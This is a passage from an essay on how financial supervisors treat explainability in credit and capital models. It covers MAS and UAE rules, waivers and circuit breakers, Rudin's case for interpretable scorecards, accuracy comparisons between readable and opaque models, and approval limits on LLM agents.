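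The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) uses the word "explainable" broadly. A footnote in its information paper *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024) describes models made of many boosted decision trees as explainable because a bank can extract the relative importance of their features. But this ranks the features across all of a model's predictions, so a bank that met the standard could still give a particular applicant the wrong reason for its decision.

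Supervisors differ most over models that a bank buys. American regulators consider it sound practice to develop an understanding of a supplier's model, even if the supplier withholds the code and data. In Singapore, a firm is accountable for third-party AI in the services it delivers, as CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports. Under the United Arab Emirates' rule, a third-party model is unfit for purpose unless the firm fully understands it. Taken literally, this would exclude every outside LLM, so a bank there would have to ask the central bank how much understanding is enough.

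### Tiers, waivers and circuit breakers

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest tailoring the requirements to the risk of each use. Our lender might need almost no explanation for an LLM that searches the staff handbook, but a good deal for a model that refuses loans. Developers could be required to justify a complex model by showing how much it outperforms simpler ones under very different conditions.

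The more controversial proposal would let supervisors allow a model that falls short of the explainability standard if it performs "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones. The shortfall would have to be limited, and the firm would need frequent stability tests (some by outsiders), continuous monitoring, human oversight and better control of data. For uses that could seriously harm the firm or its customers, the firm should be ready to stop using the model quickly.

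A circuit breaker automates that last safeguard by halting a model when something extreme or unexpected happens. Suppose our lender receives 400 applications on a typical day and refuses 30% of them. If nothing changes, it would refuse between about 100 and 140 on most days. The lender could set the software to stop issuing decisions at 160 refusals in a day and send the remaining applications to employees, or to an older scorecard that it keeps ready. A data feed that set everyone's income to zero would probably trip the breaker on the first day instead of running for nine days.

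But a circuit breaker won't detect a fault that adds two wrong refusals a day, even if they all affect people under 30. The experiments on AI advice suggest that people overseeing a model often accept its wrong recommendations. These safeguards limit the damage an opaque model can do, but they don't give applicants the reasons for the decision.

The FSI paper is more cautious about models that banks use to calculate their required capital. Supervisors could allow complex AI only for certain risks and exposures, or apply a stricter output floor. Under Basel III, the international standard for bank capital, a bank's own models can't reduce its risk-weighted assets (the total on which its capital requirement depends) below 72.5% of the figure from the standard formula. If the formula gives €100 million and the bank's model gives €60 million, the bank must use €72.5 million. A floor of 85% for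 AI models would raise that to €85 million. The bank would then gain less from using a model that nobody could explain, and an error in the model would do less harm.

In a 2025 paper summarised by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the International Association of Insurance Supervisors describes a more conservative option. An insurer could use only simple, explainable systems, or use complex ones only to challenge and fine-tune traditional models. The association also says insurers should consider a simpler model where the risk is high or the explanation tools have limitations. SHAP and LIME disagree or mislead so often that the condition about explanation tools could cover many models.

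### A scorecard that anyone can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks companies should choose the simpler model far more often. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argues that an explanation of an opaque model must be wrong in some cases. If it matched the model in every case, the company could use the explanation instead of the model.

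Here is a scorecard our lender could use in place of the small model we used to illustrate SHAP. More points mean more risk, and the lender refuses any applicant with more than 40 points.

| Item | Risk points |
|---|---|
| Every applicant | 10 |
| Low income | +15 |
| High debt | +25 |

It gives different scores from the earlier model but makes the same decisions:

| Applicant | Earlier model | Scorecard | Decision under both |
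|---|---|---|---|
| Normal income, low debt | 10 | 10 | Approve |
| Low income only | 20 | 25 | Approve |
| High debt only | 30 | 35 | Approve |
| Both | 70 | 50 | Refuse |

Our applicant has both problems. Her 50 points are the sum of 10, 15 and 25, which she could check herself. Because the points are exact, the lender doesn't need altered copies of her data or a method for dividing up an interaction. It still has to decide how to rank the reasons, since American lenders can compare an applicant's points with either of two averages.

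The scorecard omits the earlier model's finding that low income and high debt are much worse together than apart. This would matter if the lender used the score to set interest rates, which its documentation rules out. The scorecard could include the finding by assigning 10 points for low income, 20 for high debt and a further 30 for having both. It would then match the earlier model exactly and still be readable. Larger models of this kind, called generalised additive models, use a curve for each feature, and some add a limited number of interactions between pairs of features.

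Inspecting a model can reveal faults that its test results don't show. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, used additive models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The model had learned that asthma lowered the risk. Asthmatic patients in the data did die less often, because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care, but a hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have endangered them. Doctors could see the mistake in the asthma term and remove it.

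But even a readable type of model can be hard to read. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a theory that people can follow only about seven rules. An additive version of the lender's full model would have 38 curves. People can also miss a visible mistake, as they did with the apartment formula that overvalued bathrooms.

### How much accuracy does a readable model lose?

For data in tables, a readable model is often only slightly less accurate than an opaque one, and sometimes just as accurate. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine learning models on 20 datasets, and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability across 68,500 runs with different settings. *AI Can Be Both Accurate and Transparent* (Candelon, Evgeniou and Martens, 2023) found that readable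 and opaque models were about equally accurate on almost 70% of nearly 100 datasets.

The result depends on which readable model a company tries. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, tested several models that predicted from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000. They measured how often a model ranked a randomly chosen high earner above a randomly chosen person who earned less:

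| Model | Correct rankings |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression, a traditional linear model | 90.7% |
| XGBoost, a large set of boosted trees | 92.7% |
| A modern additive model | 92.8% |

The additive model achieved the same two-percentage-point gain over logistic regression as XGBoost, without being opaque. A company that compared XGBoost only with logistic regression would wrongly conclude that the gain required an opaque model. The researchers worked at Microsoft and had developed the additive model, so they had an interest in its success, but the later comparisons had similar results.

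A well-known example from criminal justice is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its supplier keeps the formula secret. *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) found that COMPAS was right about 65% of the time, compared with about 67% for a linear model that used only the defendant's age and number of previous convictions.

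Rudin argues that many different models usually fit the same data about equally well, so there is a good chance that a simple one is among them. This is a reason to look for a simple model, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists. In the comparison by Candelon and colleagues, the opaque model was better on roughly three datasets in ten. New methods may also widen the gap. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural network trained on millions of artificial tables. On datasets of up to 10,000 rows, it beat carefully tuned tree models on average.

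A lender can therefore find out what readability costs only by building both kinds of model on its own loans.

### Where simple models stop working

The argument for simpler models depends on features that mean something individually, such as income or debt. A single pixel means almost nothing, and a word's meaning depends on the words around it. The argument still partly holds for images, because Rudin and colleagues have built image classifiers whose labels can be explained by showing similar parts of training pictures. But no scorecard can interpret a freelance translator's bank statements as well as an LLM can.

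The lender could ask the LLM for the translator's income in each month, with page references, instead of asking whether her income is irregular. Ordinary software would then count the months below €1,500, and the scorecard would add five points for each. If it counted two, the lender could tell her in the letter that those months added ten points. The translator could reply that the LLM had missed a payment in March, and an employee could correct the figure without knowing why the LLM overlooked it.

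The lender loses some information by doing this. An LLM that judged the whole statement might detect that the translator's clients always pay, but late, which a count of low months would miss. If that pattern predicts repayment, the lender could add it to the scorecard as another feature, but it can do this only for patterns that someone has thought of and can define.

An agent is harder to replace with a simpler model, because its output is a series of actions rather than a score. But the lender can limit the agent's freedom to act. The FRC notes that designers can fix the steps in advance instead of letting an LLM plan them, which usually reduces the risk but makes the system less flexible. They can also set rules for which tools the agent may use and when a person must authorise an action. Our lender's complaints agent may read a file and draft a reply, but can't send it without approval.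 A director can understand that rule even though nobody can fully explain why the agent drafted the reply as it did.

Supervisors haven't settled what to require of AI agents. The American guidance leaves them out. Singapore's covers them, but Tan (2026), in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*, reports that MAS will consult in 2027 on what further guidance would be useful.

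### A waiver or a ban?

Rudin's proposed ban is narrower than the paper's title suggests. For certain high-stakes decisions, a company couldn't use an opaque model if an interpretable one performed equally well. A weaker version would only require the company to report how accurate interpretable models were on the same problem. The FSI paper's waiver would also depend on a comparison, so the two proposals disagree mainly about a model that performs better but can't be explained. Rudin's rule would let the company use such a model, while the waiver would be stricter, allowing it only if the improvement were clear and the safeguards adequate.

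A ban on opaque models would go further than either, but it would harm some borrowers and applicants. A lender with a less accurate credit model refuses more people who would have repaid, or lends more to people who can't. The people wrongly refused would get a clear reason, but with a better model they would have got the loan. A ban would also need a legal test of which models count as interpretable, and companies could pass it with an additive model of 300 features that nobody reads.

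Waivers have a different weakness, which is that the company applying for one also runs the comparison. Our lender's documentation claims that its neural network produces 9% fewer defaults than the old scorecard at the same approval rate. Suppose someone tested both on 10,000 loans along with a modern additive model, and got these invented results:

| Model | Defaults per 10,000 loans |
|---|---|
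| Old scorecard | 400 |
| New additive model | 370 |
| Neural network | 364 |

The network prevents 36 more defaults than the old scorecard but only six more than the additive model, a difference that could easily be chance. The lender would keep any savings, while every refused applicant would receive less certain reasons. A supervisor who saw only the comparison with the scorecard might grant a waiver for the opaque network, even though the additive model would achieve most of the improvement. Spotting this takes expertise, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues acknowledge that authorities will have to train their staff to assess what firms submit.

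When a company uses tabular data to make decisions about individuals, the better rule is to start with an interpretable model and require the company to prove that it needs something else. To prove this, the company should compare its preferred model with the best interpretable model a competent team can build, and people who built neither should test both on the same data. Our lender can't yet meet that standard, because it has compared its network only with a scorecard it was already planning to replace.
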